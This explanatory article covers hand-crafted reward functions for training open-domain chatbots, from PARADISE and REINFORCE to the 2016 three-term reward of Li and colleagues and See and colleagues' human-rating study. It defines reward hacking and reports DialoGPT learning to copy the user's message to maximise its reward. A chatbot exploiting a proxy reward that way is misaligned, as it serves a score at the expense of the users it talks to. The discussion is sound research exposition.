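# Hand-Crafted Reward Functions for Open-Domain Dialogue

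## Why open conversation has no ready-made reward

A hand-crafted reward function for open-domain dialogue is a rule, written by a designer, that gives each of a chatbot's replies a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot by trial and error to produce replies that score higher. "Open-domain" means that the conversation has no fixed task or topic, like small talk between strangers rather than the purchase of a train ticket. Researchers began writing such rules for neural chatbots around 2016, for example to reward a reply that did not repeat the same speaker's previous one.

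Researchers wrote reward rules by hand because open conversation has no built-in score. A chess game ends in a win, loss or draw, and a program passes or fails its tests. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) makes the same distinction for current language models, between mathematics and code, which have reference answers or executable tests, and open-ended requests, which have many valid answers and no single criterion that separates good from bad.

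### Tickets and small talk

Dialogue systems that do a job are on the chess side of that line, more or less. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a general way to score them, with a railway enquiry line as the running example. A caller wants an evening train from Torino to Milano. The whole task reduces to four blanks: departure city, arrival city, part of the day, and departure time. If the right values fill all four at the end of the call, the call succeeded, whatever route the conversation took to get there. The score is

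$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,N(c_i)$$

Here κ measures how often the system fills in the blanks correctly, corrected for chance. The costs $c_i$ include measures such as the total number of utterances and the number spent repairing misunderstandings. $N$ puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The designer chooses what to measure, and a regression on users' satisfaction ratings sets the weights α and $w_i$. In the worked example, with made-up data for sixteen users, the regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The system that double-checked every detail filled in the blanks more reliably than the other system but got a lower overall score because its callers spent so long correcting it.

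*PARADISE* was a tool for evaluation, but later researchers used its score as a training reward. Others used a simpler reward. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) trained a telephone service for restaurants in Cambridge with 20 points for a successful call, minus one point per turn. A successful call of six turns earns 14, and a failed one of the same length earns −6.

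Even task success can be hard to judge. Su and colleagues give the example of a paid test user who is told to find an expensive English restaurant and ask for its phone number and address. The user forgets to ask for the address and hangs up satisfied. The call failed according to the instructions, but the user rates it a success. Real callers have no such instructions, so their calls can't be checked this way. Still, everyone in this dispute accepts that success exists and disagrees only about how to observe it. The same kind of reward is in use today. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) trains language models on conversations in which the user reveals a question piece by piece, and gives a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer.

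Neither half of the formula, the penalty per turn or the check for success at the end, suits open chat. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) lists short dialogues as a characteristic of task-oriented systems and long ones as a characteristic of conversational agents, so the per-turn penalty, if anything, has the wrong sign. Open chat also has no end state to check. Grice (1975) wrote in *Logic and Conversation* that the purpose of a casual conversation may be "so indefinite as to leave very considerable latitude to the participants". He thought that neighbours chatting over a wall do share an aim, but only a second-order one, that each should for the time being take up the other's passing interests. It is hard to see what one could check at the end to find out whether they had done so.

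Asghar, Poupart and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation* that rewards for task dialogue are "easy to define" because they usually rest on the completion rate. For the much harder open-domain problem, researchers fell back on hand-crafted functions meant to capture desirable properties of conversation. Asghar and colleagues disliked this approach and instead had a person pick the best of five candidate replies at every turn. A hand-crafted function doesn't need a person throughout training, which probably explains much of its appeal. But Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*, objected that hand-crafted rewards are expensive to maintain, do not carry over from one domain to another, and can lose accuracy as the context grows more complex.

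### Dull replies and loops

One reason to use a reward is that chatbots trained to imitate recorded conversation wrote fluent but very boring replies. In the mid-2010s, chatbots learned from millions of recorded messages and the replies that followed them, often taken from film subtitles. Training raised the probability of the recorded reply. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) lists the top-ranked replies of one such model with their log-likelihoods, where closer to zero means more probable. When the model was asked how old it was, "I don't know" ranked first at −0.79, while "Twenty-five" was far down the list at −1.64. "I don't know" also ranked first when the model was asked for its name.

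This is partly due to the training data, since 0.45% of the subtitle sentences contained that phrase, a large share for such a varied collection. The rest is due to the method, which researchers had borrowed from machine translation. Different translations of a sentence overlap heavily in words and meaning, so learning from one of them is usually enough. But in conversation, a remark like "I like cheese", the example in *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation* (2020), can be followed by "Me too" or by any number of remarks that share nothing with that reply. The probability is split among the specific replies, so a phrase that fits after almost anything ends up more likely than any one of them.

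A partial fix was to rank candidate replies by $\log p(T|S) - \lambda \log p(T)$, where $S$ is the message and $T$ the reply. The second term penalizes replies that are probable whatever the message was. This produced more varied replies, but it still chose them one at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) describes conversations between two copies of a model with this correction. In one, the two sides ended up repeating "See you later" in turn. In another, a question about age got the answer "I'm 16", then "16?", then "I don't know what you are talking about", after which the two sides traded versions of that last line. The fourth line caused this loop because it gave the partner nothing to respond to. Training on the next turn alone cannot account for this harm, since it appears later. A reward summed over the rest of the conversation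 can, at least in principle, and the paper proposed three hand-written reward terms for that reason.

Those were small recurrent networks, and current models rarely answer a question about age with "I don't know". But they can still get stuck in loops. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), when the reward for pursuing a goal was removed, two simulated characters exchanged compliments from turn 9 to turn 17 and left a question one of them had asked unanswered.

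### From a number to a changed chatbot

*Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions of the few terms needed here. Suppose a person tells a chatbot, "I just got back from Lisbon." The chatbot replies, "How was it?" The person says it rained, and the chatbot asks, "Did you try the custard tarts?"

The state is what the chatbot has to go on when it replies, here the conversation so far. The action is the reply. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over replies $a$ given the state $s$; θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Suppose the designer's rule pays 1 for any reply that contains a question and 0 for any other. Each reply in the example earns a reward of 1, and the return, the total over the conversation, is 2. (Many systems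 discount later rewards; this one does not.)

To turn that number into a change in the model, most of the early work used REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. For each reply the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes the reply more probable. α is a step size (unrelated to the α in *PARADISE*), $R$ is the return, and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average return of recent conversations. The update makes a conversation's replies more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Without $b$, a reward rule that gives only positive values would make every reply the model tried more likely. Williams proved that, averaged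 over many samples, updates of this kind never point in a direction that lowers expected reward.

Suppose the chatbot had only three possible first replies: "How was it?" with probability 0.20, "I don't know" with 0.50, and "Nice" with 0.30. The parameters are one score per reply, converted into probabilities by an exponential formula (the softmax), and the baseline is 1, so that $R - b = 1$. One update with a step size of 0.5 raises "How was it?" to 0.32 and lowers the other two to 0.41 and 0.27. After a few thousand such updates, the chatbot asks questions.

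The formula does not refer to conversation, and the update works equally well whether $R$ comes from a panel of judges, a compiler or a count of question marks.

The formula also gives every word the same credit, whether or not it helped earn the return. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its words, $\log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is everything before the reply, and $R - b$ multiplies the whole sum. "Custard" and "the" therefore get the same multiplier, and so do both replies in the Lisbon exchange. Working out which parts of a conversation deserve the score is the credit assignment problem, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as an active research topic for language models. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) divides the problem into finding which turn mattered and which words mattered within that turn. Zhang considers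 it crude to give every word equal credit, but says this works tolerably when the output is short.

*VETTA* (2026) assigns credit to both whole actions and individual words in a text simulator. In one household task, an agent has to look at a book under a desk lamp. Its last action, switching on the lamp, gets a credit of 1.875 as a whole, and the word "desklamp" gets an extra 0.421. In an earlier action, picking up the book, the word "from" loses 0.695. This credit can be based on a definite success at the end of the task, which a chat doesn't have.

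Zhang proves that a record of text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. The proof uses a hidden variable, which in conversation could be the partner's mood. If a chatbot asks follow-up questions only of people who already feel talkative, and those conversations all go well, the transcripts alone cannot show whether the questions helped.

So one rating for a whole conversation is a weak training signal. *Sotopia-RL* (2025), a paper on training models for negotiation and cooperation, points out that the quality of a single utterance is not strictly tied to whether the conversation succeeds. *SocialRL* (2026) similarly notes that an outcome score gives no direct guidance on individual turns in a dialogue of 10 to 20 turns. A hand-crafted reward that scores each reply separately avoids some of this problem, but the designer then has to specify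 what makes a single reply good.

### Relevance and interest

People often say that a good reply is relevant and interesting, but both qualities are very hard to turn into a formula.

Relevance here means how far a reply responds to what the partner said. Grice made "Be relevant" one of his maxims of conversation but admitted that he did not know how to spell it out. What counts as relevant shifts during a conversation, and people can legitimately change the subject. Grice found such questions "exceedingly difficult". He drew a comparison with baking a cake, where someone mixing ingredients does not want an oven cloth but may need one twenty minutes later. Similarly, a reply is relevant at a particular point in a conversation, so its relevance cannot be judged from the reply alone.

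Comparing the reply with the message does not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats one of Grice's best-known examples, in which one speaker mentions being low on gas and the other answers that there is a station around the corner. The two remarks have almost no words in common. The listener connects them by knowing that stations sell gas and assuming that this one is open.

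Researchers have developed less theory about what makes a reply interesting. Asghar and colleagues asked five judges to mark replies to 100 prompts as good or bad on syntax, relevance, interestingness and engagement. They defined engagement as prompting the user to continue, for example by asking a question, but let the judges decide what counted as interesting. That seems reasonable, since interest depends on the listener. For example, the history of the custard tart will please one traveller and bore another, and will bore both if repeated.

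A response can also have one of the two qualities without the other. Deriu and colleagues observe that "I don't know" can be a sensible response to a question without being specific to it, and few people would call it interesting. A startling fact about octopuses is interesting, but it isn't a sensible reply to someone who has just mentioned a funeral.

Comparing the chatbot's reply with what a person actually said at that point might avoid all these definitions, but this also fails because good replies vary so much. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of a reported burglary. If the recorded reply was "When was the break-in?", a measure of shared words will penalise "Was anything stolen?", which is just as good. Such scores agreed poorly with human ratings.

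The remaining option is to reward a proxy, which is a quantity a program can compute, used in place of a desired quality that cannot be measured directly. In the Lisbon example, the presence of a question is a proxy for taking an interest in the other person.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure, or while making that quality worse. A chatbot that answered every message with "Why?" would get the maximum reward under the Lisbon rule, but people would soon stop talking to it.

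## Three hand-written terms: the 2016 chatbot of Li and colleagues

In 2016 Li and colleagues wrote a reward meant to break the loops that their earlier chatbot fell into when it talked to itself. They decided that a good reply should be easy to answer, add something new and fit what came before, and they wrote a formula for each. A program can compute all three from the conversation's text using already trained networks, so no person has to rate anything during training.

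Two copies of the chatbot talk to each other. A turn by one copy is $p_i$, and the other copy's answer is $q_i$. The state is only these last two turns, $[p_i, q_i]$, and the action $a$ is the next reply, $p_{i+1}$. The chatbot is a recurrent network with an encoder, which turns text into a vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder, which generates a reply from that vector word by word.

### Easy to answer, and not a repeat

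The ease-of-answering term is

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{8} \sum_{d \in D} \frac{\log P(d\,|\,a)}{|d|}$$

Here $D$ is a list of eight dull replies such as "I have no idea", and $|d|$ is the number of words in reply $d$. $P(d\,|\,a)$ is the probability that a model trained only to imitate recorded conversation would answer $a$ with $d$. The reward $r_1$ is higher when the dull replies are less likely. If their words have an average log-probability of −2, or a typical probability of about 0.14 per word, then $r_1$ is 2.

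Eight phrases don't cover every dull response, but Li and colleagues expected the list to generalise because the network represents similar phrases by similar vectors. A reply that rarely leads to these eight should therefore rarely lead to similar ones. The imitation model stays fixed while the chatbot trains, so the chatbot cannot raise $r_1$ by changing the scorer. Still, the term measures what a network trained on film subtitles is likely to output next, and a person might find the same reply easy or hard to answer for different reasons.

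The list of dull replies also depends on the data. Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, rebuilt the 2016 chatbot for Chinese and chose eight dull replies by how often they appeared in messages from a web forum. Their list includes "OK" and "I think so". It also includes "Are you a man or a woman?", which was common on the forum but is unlikely to end a conversation.

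The information-flow term penalises a speaker for repeating itself:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}})$$

The vectors $h_{p_i}$ and $h_{p_{i+1}}$ are the encoder's representations of two consecutive turns by the same speaker. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An exact repeat therefore earns $-\log 1 = 0$, and anything less similar earns more. A cosine of 0.6 gives 0.51, a cosine of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a cosine of 0.01 gives 4.61. The reward grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero. (At zero or below, the formula has no value at all, so anyone who implements it has to decide what to do there.)

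Some novelty is clearly desirable, but this term always rewards more of it. It also compares a turn only with the same speaker's previous turn, not with what the partner has just said.

### Mutual information as a relevance term

Something has to hold the chatbot to the subject, and that is the job of the semantic-coherence term:

$$r_3 = \frac{\log P(a\,|\,p_i, q_i)}{|a|} + \frac{\log P_{\text{back}}(q_i\,|\,a)}{|q_i|}$$

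$|a|$ and $|q_i|$ are the numbers of words in the reply and in the partner's last turn. The forward half is the imitation model's probability of the reply given the conversation. The backward half, $P_{\text{back}}$, is the probability of the partner's message given the reply, and it comes from a second model trained with messages and replies swapped. "Did you try the custard tarts?" narrows down what the partner might have said, but "I don't know" could follow almost any message, so the backward model spreads its probability over a huge number of messages and assigns very little to the actual one.

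This formula goes back to the penalty on generic replies in the 2015 paper by Li and colleagues. Mutual information measures how much more often a message $S$ and a reply $T$ occur together than they would by chance, and for a single pair it is

$$\log \frac{p(S,T)}{p(S)\,p(T)} = \log p(T|S) - \log p(T)$$

Putting a weight λ on the last term gives the 2015 ranking rule. Bayes' theorem says that $\log p(T) = \log p(S) + \log p(T|S) - \log p(S|T)$. Substituting this into the rule gives

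$$\lambda\,[\log p(S|T) - \log p(S)] + (1-\lambda)\log p(T|S)$$

The term $\log p(S)$ is the same for every candidate reply, so it doesn't affect the ranking. When λ is one half, the remaining terms weight the forward and backward log probabilities equally, as $r_3$ does, except that $r_3$ also divides each by a length.

This measures relevance much better than counting shared words does, because a backward model trained on enough conversations can learn to connect Grice's low tank with the station around the corner. But the forward half gives high scores to predictable replies, which are often boring, and low scores to apt remarks that few people would have thought of.

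The human evidence from 2015 is positive but modest. Five judges compared each pair of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages, and the version with the backward model beat the ordinary one by 0.11 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.14. The judges were told to prefer replies that were more specific to the message, which is roughly what the formula computes. The formula only chose among candidates that the ordinary model had already written, so it couldn't help when all of them were dull. Another drawback, noted in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018), is that the method requires training a whole extra model in reverse.

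Using a score to choose among candidate replies is much safer than training on the same score. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, tried both with a larger chatbot, a transformer trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges. They first had it write 16 replies to each message and kept the one from which a backward model could best predict the message. Judges found this reply more relevant than the ordinary one in 52% of comparisons and less relevant in 40%. They also found it more informative and interesting, by 54% to 41%.

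Then Zhang and colleagues made the backward probability a reward and trained the chatbot on it with policy gradient. The reward rose steadily as the chatbot learned to repeat the user's message, because no reply predicts a message better than a copy of it. A set of 16 ordinary replies rarely includes an exact copy, but training can search over all possible strings of words. Zhang and colleagues had not seen this collapse with recurrent networks and guessed that the transformer, being more powerful, learned to exploit the reward more easily.

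The 2016 reward has some protection against parroting. People don't often repeat each other word for word, so the forward half of $r_3$ would probably give a copied message a low score. The information-flow term would not help, since it does not use the partner's turn.

### The weights, and an example with invented numbers

The full reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$$

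Li and colleagues chose the weights themselves, whereas *PARADISE* had fitted its weights to users' ratings. How much novelty counts relative to relevance is therefore the designers' guess.

The earlier example of the traveller from Lisbon illustrates the effect. The chatbot has asked "How was it?" and the traveller has answered that it rained. Two possible replies are "Was it cold as well?" and "Do you play football?" The numbers below are invented.

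| | "Was it cold as well?" | "Do you play football?" |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of answering, $r_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine with the chatbot's previous turn | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Information flow, $r_2$ | 0.51 | 3.00 |
| Semantic coherence, $r_3$ | −4 | −5 |
| Total reward | −1.37 | −1.25 |

The question about football scores higher. Both questions are equally easy to answer, and the coherence term penalizes the football question by only half a point for having nothing to do with rain. The information-flow term more than offsets that penalty because the football question is so unlike "How was it?" With these values, the off-topic question scores higher at any cosine below about 0.08. More generally, the chatbot can offset each lost point of coherence by cutting the cosine to a little under a seventh of its value.

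The example doesn't show that the chatbot will always change the subject. Gibberish would still score badly, because the coherence term can also fall without limit. How often a cosine gets near 0.05 also depends on how widely the encoder spreads its vectors. The reward is more likely to favor fluent, mildly irrelevant replies, which lose little coherence and may gain a lot of novelty.

### Training in three stages

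Before using reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained the chatbot to imitate film subtitles, using about 80 million pairs in which the input was two consecutive sentences and the target was the next one. They did this because a network with random parameters would produce random words and almost never a good reply.

The imitation model's replies were too dull for it to learn much from its own conversations, so Li and colleagues next trained it to maximize mutual information alone. The chatbot wrote candidate replies, the forward and backward models scored them, and policy gradient made the higher-scoring ones more likely. At first the reward applied only to the end of each reply, while the opening words were still trained with the imitation objective. Li and colleagues then gradually extended the reward to the whole reply.

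Only the last stage used the full three-term reward and self-play. One copy of the chatbot received a line from the subtitles and replied to it, the other copy replied to that, and so on. The simulated conversations began at two turns and grew to at most five. With five candidate replies at each step, a single opening line can lead to 3,125 different five-turn conversations, so simulating longer ones was impractical. From 10 million opening lines, Li and colleagues kept the 0.8 million least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about", because an opening like "Why?" gives the chatbot too little to respond to.

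The update is a version of REINFORCE:

$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \sum_{i} \nabla \log p(a_i|p_i,q_i) \sum_{j=1}^{T} r(a_j,[p_j,q_j])$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, and $T$ is the number of turns. The inner sum runs over the whole conversation, so a reply that leads to a dead end two turns later is penalized, but so are the good replies around it.

Li and colleagues compared their approach to that of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that also learned by imitation before it played against itself. A game of Go has a winner, but the only measure of success in the chatbot's self-play was the formula.

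### What the judges preferred

In the main test, judges compared the finished chatbot with the mutual-information model, with three judges assessing each item. For the single-turn questions, they saw 500 messages with a reply from each system. For the multi-turn question, they read 200 pairs of five-turn conversations that each system had held with itself.

| Question to the judges | New chatbot better | Mutual-information model better | Tie |
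|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to respond to? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Which conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The multi-turn gain is large and fits the argument for using reinforcement learning. Single replies were hardly better than before, but the conversations they led to were much better, as one would expect if the old model's main fault was saying things that caused trouble later. The comparison model already used mutual information, so the improvement must come from the other two terms, the self-play, or both, but the experiment doesn't show which.

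The sample replies suggest how the chatbot did it. When asked its age, the mutual-information model answered "I'm 16," while the new chatbot answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?" Li and colleagues noticed that the new chatbot tended to hand the conversation back by ending its turns with a question, although the reward had no term for questions. This probably made its replies easier to respond to, but finding out whether people want a chatbot to ask more questions required ratings from people talking to one, which later researchers collected. The chatbot also sometimes asked a question instead of answering, as when it replied to "What's your full name?" with "What's yours?"

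Li and colleagues also measured how long the chatbot could keep talking to itself. Starting from 1,000 opening messages, the imitation model lasted 2.68 turns on average, the mutual-information model 3.40 and the new chatbot 4.48. A conversation ended when one side produced one of eight listed dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same side shared more than 80% of their words. The reward had trained the chatbot to avoid drawing eight dull replies and to make its consecutive turns different, so the length test mostly checks whether the training worked as intended. It provides little evidence about whether these were the right things to reward.

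The new chatbot also used a more varied vocabulary. Its ratio of different words to total words was 0.017, compared with 0.011 for the mutual-information model and 0.0062 for the imitation model. Variety is an improvement on repeated "I don't know" replies, but a chatbot that changed the subject at random would also score well on this measure.

The judges' ratings don't have this circularity, but they are limited because nobody in the experiment talked to the chatbot. The judges read conversations between two copies of the same program and picked the better one. The question about overall quality also did not ask separately about relevance or interest, so a judge may have preferred the conversation that wasn't stuck. That would have been a sensible preference given how the older model behaved, but it would have made the test quite easy for the newer model to win.

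### Longer loops and changes of subject

The new chatbot still got stuck, but later and less obviously. In one conversation that Li and colleagues print, the first speaker asks the second's name, and the second answers "Daniel." The first asks his age, and the second says he is twelve and asks the first's name. The first also answers "Daniel." When the second asks his age, he too says he is twelve and asks the second's name, and the exchange repeats indefinitely.

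The loop consists of three lines: "Twelve. What's your name?", "Daniel." and "How old are you?" The information-flow term detects no repetition because it compares consecutive turns by the same speaker. The speakers alternate, so those turns are two lines apart, and in a loop of three, lines two apart are never the same. The other terms barely penalize the loop either, since each line responds sensibly to the one before it and most of the lines invite an easy answer. The length test would miss the loop for the same reason as the reward, and Li and colleagues had capped the test at fewer than eight turns to limit the effect of circular conversations. They blamed these conversations on the system's short memory, as its state covers only the last two turns.

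Language models are much larger now, but they still become repetitive when they talk to each other. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two models of 12 and 13 billion parameters that had not been trained as chat assistants. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models fell into repetition within 25 rounds. One conversation that began with train stations at night ended in a list of local shops the speaker liked. Some of the conversations that avoided repetition drifted far from their starting topics, and a few abruptly turned into computer code or lists of numbers.

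Newer chat assistants are less likely to repeat a phrase forever, but their conversations with themselves are still unrepresentative of conversation in general. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. The debates started out alike and then settled into a style typical of each model, whatever the topic. The same thing happened when neither copy had a side to defend. Ko and Geiping also describe a 2025 Anthropic report that, in more than 90% of its conversations with itself, Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. A designer who trains on self-play today would still be rewarding replies to an unusual conversation partner.

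Li and colleagues also reported that the chatbot sometimes started a less relevant topic. They attributed this fault to the reward's built-in trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition, the same trade-off as in the football example.

Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a different reward. Their chatbot first chose a type of move, such as asking about the current topic or switching to a new one, and then wrote a reply of that type. They trained the choice of move with a reward that put two thirds of its weight on how long the simulated conversation would last and one third on a learned relevance score. After this training, 94.4% of the chatbot's simulated conversations included a change of topic, up from 65.4%. The share of replies that judges rated irrelevant, senseless or ungrammatical rose from 27.9% to 34.1%. But the share in the top category, for replies that were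 relevant, natural, informative and interesting, also rose, from 24.4% to 27.3%.

Their experiment also included conversations with people, which the 2016 paper lacked. Five testers each held 100 conversations with the rebuilt 2016 chatbot, ending each one when they thought it could not continue or when the chatbot repeated itself. The conversations lasted 4.54 turns on average, about the same as the 4.36 turns when the chatbot talked to a copy of itself. In a separate rating of single replies, 39% of the chatbot's replies were in the bottom category and 14% in the top one. That was better than a plain imitation model, which had 48% and 4%, but worse than another model trained without any reward, which had 35% and 18%.

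These figures deserve some caution because Xu and colleagues used the 2016 chatbot as a baseline, in a new language and on new data, and Li and colleagues might have tuned it better. Xu and colleagues also did not compare it with a mutual-information model, so they did not retest the 72% to 12% result. Their results give a more general reason to distrust self-play as a test. Their chatbot's conversations lasted 3.5 turns longer than the 2016 chatbot's when each talked to itself, but only about one turn longer when each talked to people.

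Li and colleagues acknowledged that a manually defined reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and wrote that ideally the rewards would come from people. In the dissertation that includes this work, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Jiwei Li added that human rewards are costly and hard to scale. The group therefore took its next reward from a classifier trained to tell human conversation from the chatbot's.

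## Four measurable features tested against human ratings

The 2016 reward was based on the assumption that people would prefer a chatbot that repeated itself less and kept closer to the subject. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested assumptions of this kind against people's ratings. The researchers varied four features of one chatbot's replies: how much it repeated itself, how rare its words were, how similar its replies were to the partner's last message, and how often it asked a question. They then asked people who had talked to each version to rate it.

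See and colleagues set each feature directly, without reinforcement learning. When a chatbot trained on a reward turns out badly, either the reward or the training may be at fault. In their study, a bad rating is evidence against either the feature or the method used to set it.

### Setting a feature by hand

The chatbot was a small recurrent network trained first on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on PersonaChat, a collection of about 9,000 conversations between paid strangers. Each participant received a few invented facts to present as their own, such as "I'm left handed", and instructions to get to know the other person.

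Conditional training is one way to set a feature. A program labels every recorded reply with its value for the feature, and the network learns to predict the reply from the conversation and the label. After training, the researcher supplies the label they want. For questions the label is a rate, so a setting of 7 means about 70% of replies should contain a question mark. The researcher fixes the rate for the whole conversation, and the network's predictions determine which replies contain the questions.

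The other way, weighted decoding, needs no retraining. The chatbot writes one word at a time, and weighted decoding changes the score of each candidate for the next word, $v$, to

$$\log P(v\,|\,x, y_{<t}) + \sum_i \beta_i f_i(v)$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far, $f_i$ is a feature of the word and $\beta_i$ is its weight. A weight of zero leaves the chatbot as it was. This is quite close to a hand-crafted reward, since it adds the designer's terms to the model's own log-probability, but it applies them word by word while the chatbot writes.

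For rarity, See and colleagues used the normalised inverse document frequency (NIDF):

$$\text{IDF}(v) = \log\frac{R}{c_v}, \qquad \text{NIDF}(v) = \frac{\text{IDF}(v) - \text{IDF}_{\min}}{\text{IDF}_{\max} - \text{IDF}_{\min}}$$

$R$ is the number of replies in the data and $c_v$ is the number that contain the word. The minimum and maximum are taken over the whole vocabulary, so the most common word scores 0 and the rarest scores 1. Suppose there are 100,000 replies, with the most common word in half of them and the rarest in one. A word that appears in 100 replies then scores 0.57.

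For similarity they used the cosine between two vectors:

$$f_{\text{sim}}(v) = \cos(e_v, s_\ell) = \frac{e_v \cdot s_\ell}{\|e_v\|\,\|s_\ell\|}$$

Here $e_v$ is a ready-made vector for the word, and $s_\ell$ is a vector for the partner's last message $\ell$, roughly a weighted average of its word vectors. With a weight of 5, if one word's cosine is 0.4 higher than another's, its log-probability rises by 2 relative to the other's, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7.4.

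Neither method worked for every feature. Conditional training barely learned similarity, which is a relation between two messages, so all the similarity results come from weighted decoding. Conditional training worked better for questions, because weighted decoding can only adjust the weight of question words. It sometimes produced replies like "Who? When? How?", and it could also suppress harmless statements that contain a question word, such as "I'm learning how to knit".

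See and colleagues tested 28 configurations, each with more than 100 crowdworkers. A crowdworker chatted with the bot for six turns and then answered eight questions, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. The questions covered enjoyment (called "engagement" in the study), interest, listening, inquisitiveness, repetition, fluency, making sense, and whether the partner seemed human. See and colleagues adjusted the scores below for strict and lenient raters. Each score has an uncertainty of roughly 0.1, so small differences don't mean much.

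### Repetition

Reducing repetition raised all eight human ratings. In the unmodified chatbot, 47% of two-word sequences had already appeared in its own earlier turns, compared with 5% for the people in PersonaChat. See and colleagues penalised these repeats heavily and banned repeated content words, which brought the figure below 1%. Engagement rose from 2.29 to 2.82, interest from 2.29 to 2.84, and listening from 2.47 to 3.10. Human partners scored 3.04, 2.92 and 3.32 on the same questions.

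Some simple proxies work. Penalizing repetition probably worked because the best amount of repetition is close to the lowest possible amount, so a rule that always pushes for less ends up at a level people like, or at least don't mind. A complete ban on repeated two-word sequences gave an engagement score of 2.87, and a milder penalty that matched the human rate of repetition gave 2.82.

Unlike the 2016 reward, the rule compared each new reply with all of the chatbot's earlier turns, so it would have flagged the loop in which both speakers were called Daniel.

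But the repetition penalty also made the chatbot ask fewer questions. Many questions begin with "do you" or "what is", and the penalty discouraged the chatbot from using these phrases twice. A chatbot set to ask a question in every reply did so only 80% of the time with the penalty on. See and colleagues had to relax the penalty to raise the rate to 99.5%.

In a later blog post about the work, See wrote that the baseline had a fault that may have been avoidable. It used beam search, which looks for the most probable reply, and research published after the experiment identified such methods as a key cause of repetitive and generic text. Much of the gain may therefore have come from undoing the effects of beam search.

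### Similarity to the partner's message

Similarity is the most obvious proxy for relevance, but none of the weights See and colleagues tried for it did better than a weight of zero.

| Weight on similarity | Average cosine with partner's message | Listening | Making sense | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.73 | 3.12 | 2.47 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.21 | 3.70 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 3.13 | 3.41 | 2.80 |
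| 10 | 0.67 | 2.90 | 3.12 | 2.56 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.49 | 2.63 | 2.25 |
| Human partner | 0.17 | 3.32 | 3.68 | 2.92 |

Raising the feature's weight increased the measured similarity between the chatbot's answer and its partner's question, as intended. When a partner asked whether the chatbot often went to get coffee, the unmodified version answered, "I do, when I am not playing the piano." At a weight of 5 it answered, "I do, usually at starbucks." At a weight of 11 the answer was mostly a list: "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." Every word in the list is close to "coffee", so the list has a very high cosine.

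The result at a weight of 5 surprised See and colleagues. They had read 100 examples beforehand and judged that this version ignored the user less often, but crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener. That difference, 3.21 against 3.13, is well within the uncertainty, so it is safer to say that listening did not improve. The drop in making sense, from 3.70 to 3.41, is more convincing. The researchers noted that the chatbot also used rarer words at this setting, with an average rarity of 0.197 instead of 0.178, and so took more risks. They suggested that crowdworkers mind slightly nonsensical replies more than the researchers do, and mind bland, unrelated ones less.

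In See's examples, the chatbot set to give replies more similar to the user's messages could produce good, relevant ones, but it mirrored the user too much and made false connections. When one user mentioned "mickey d's", slang for McDonald's, the chatbot connected it with Mickey Mouse, because word vectors don't distinguish a shared name from a shared topic.

The human row in the table suggests a more basic problem, which is that listening well doesn't require much similarity of this kind. People's replies in PersonaChat had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the previous message, hardly more than the unmodified chatbot's 0.14, yet human partners got the best listening score. This fits Grice's example of the petrol station. A weight of 5 took the chatbot to more than twice the human level, and See and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and 5. A very small weight might have helped,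 but probably not much, since the unmodified chatbot was already within 0.03 of the human level.

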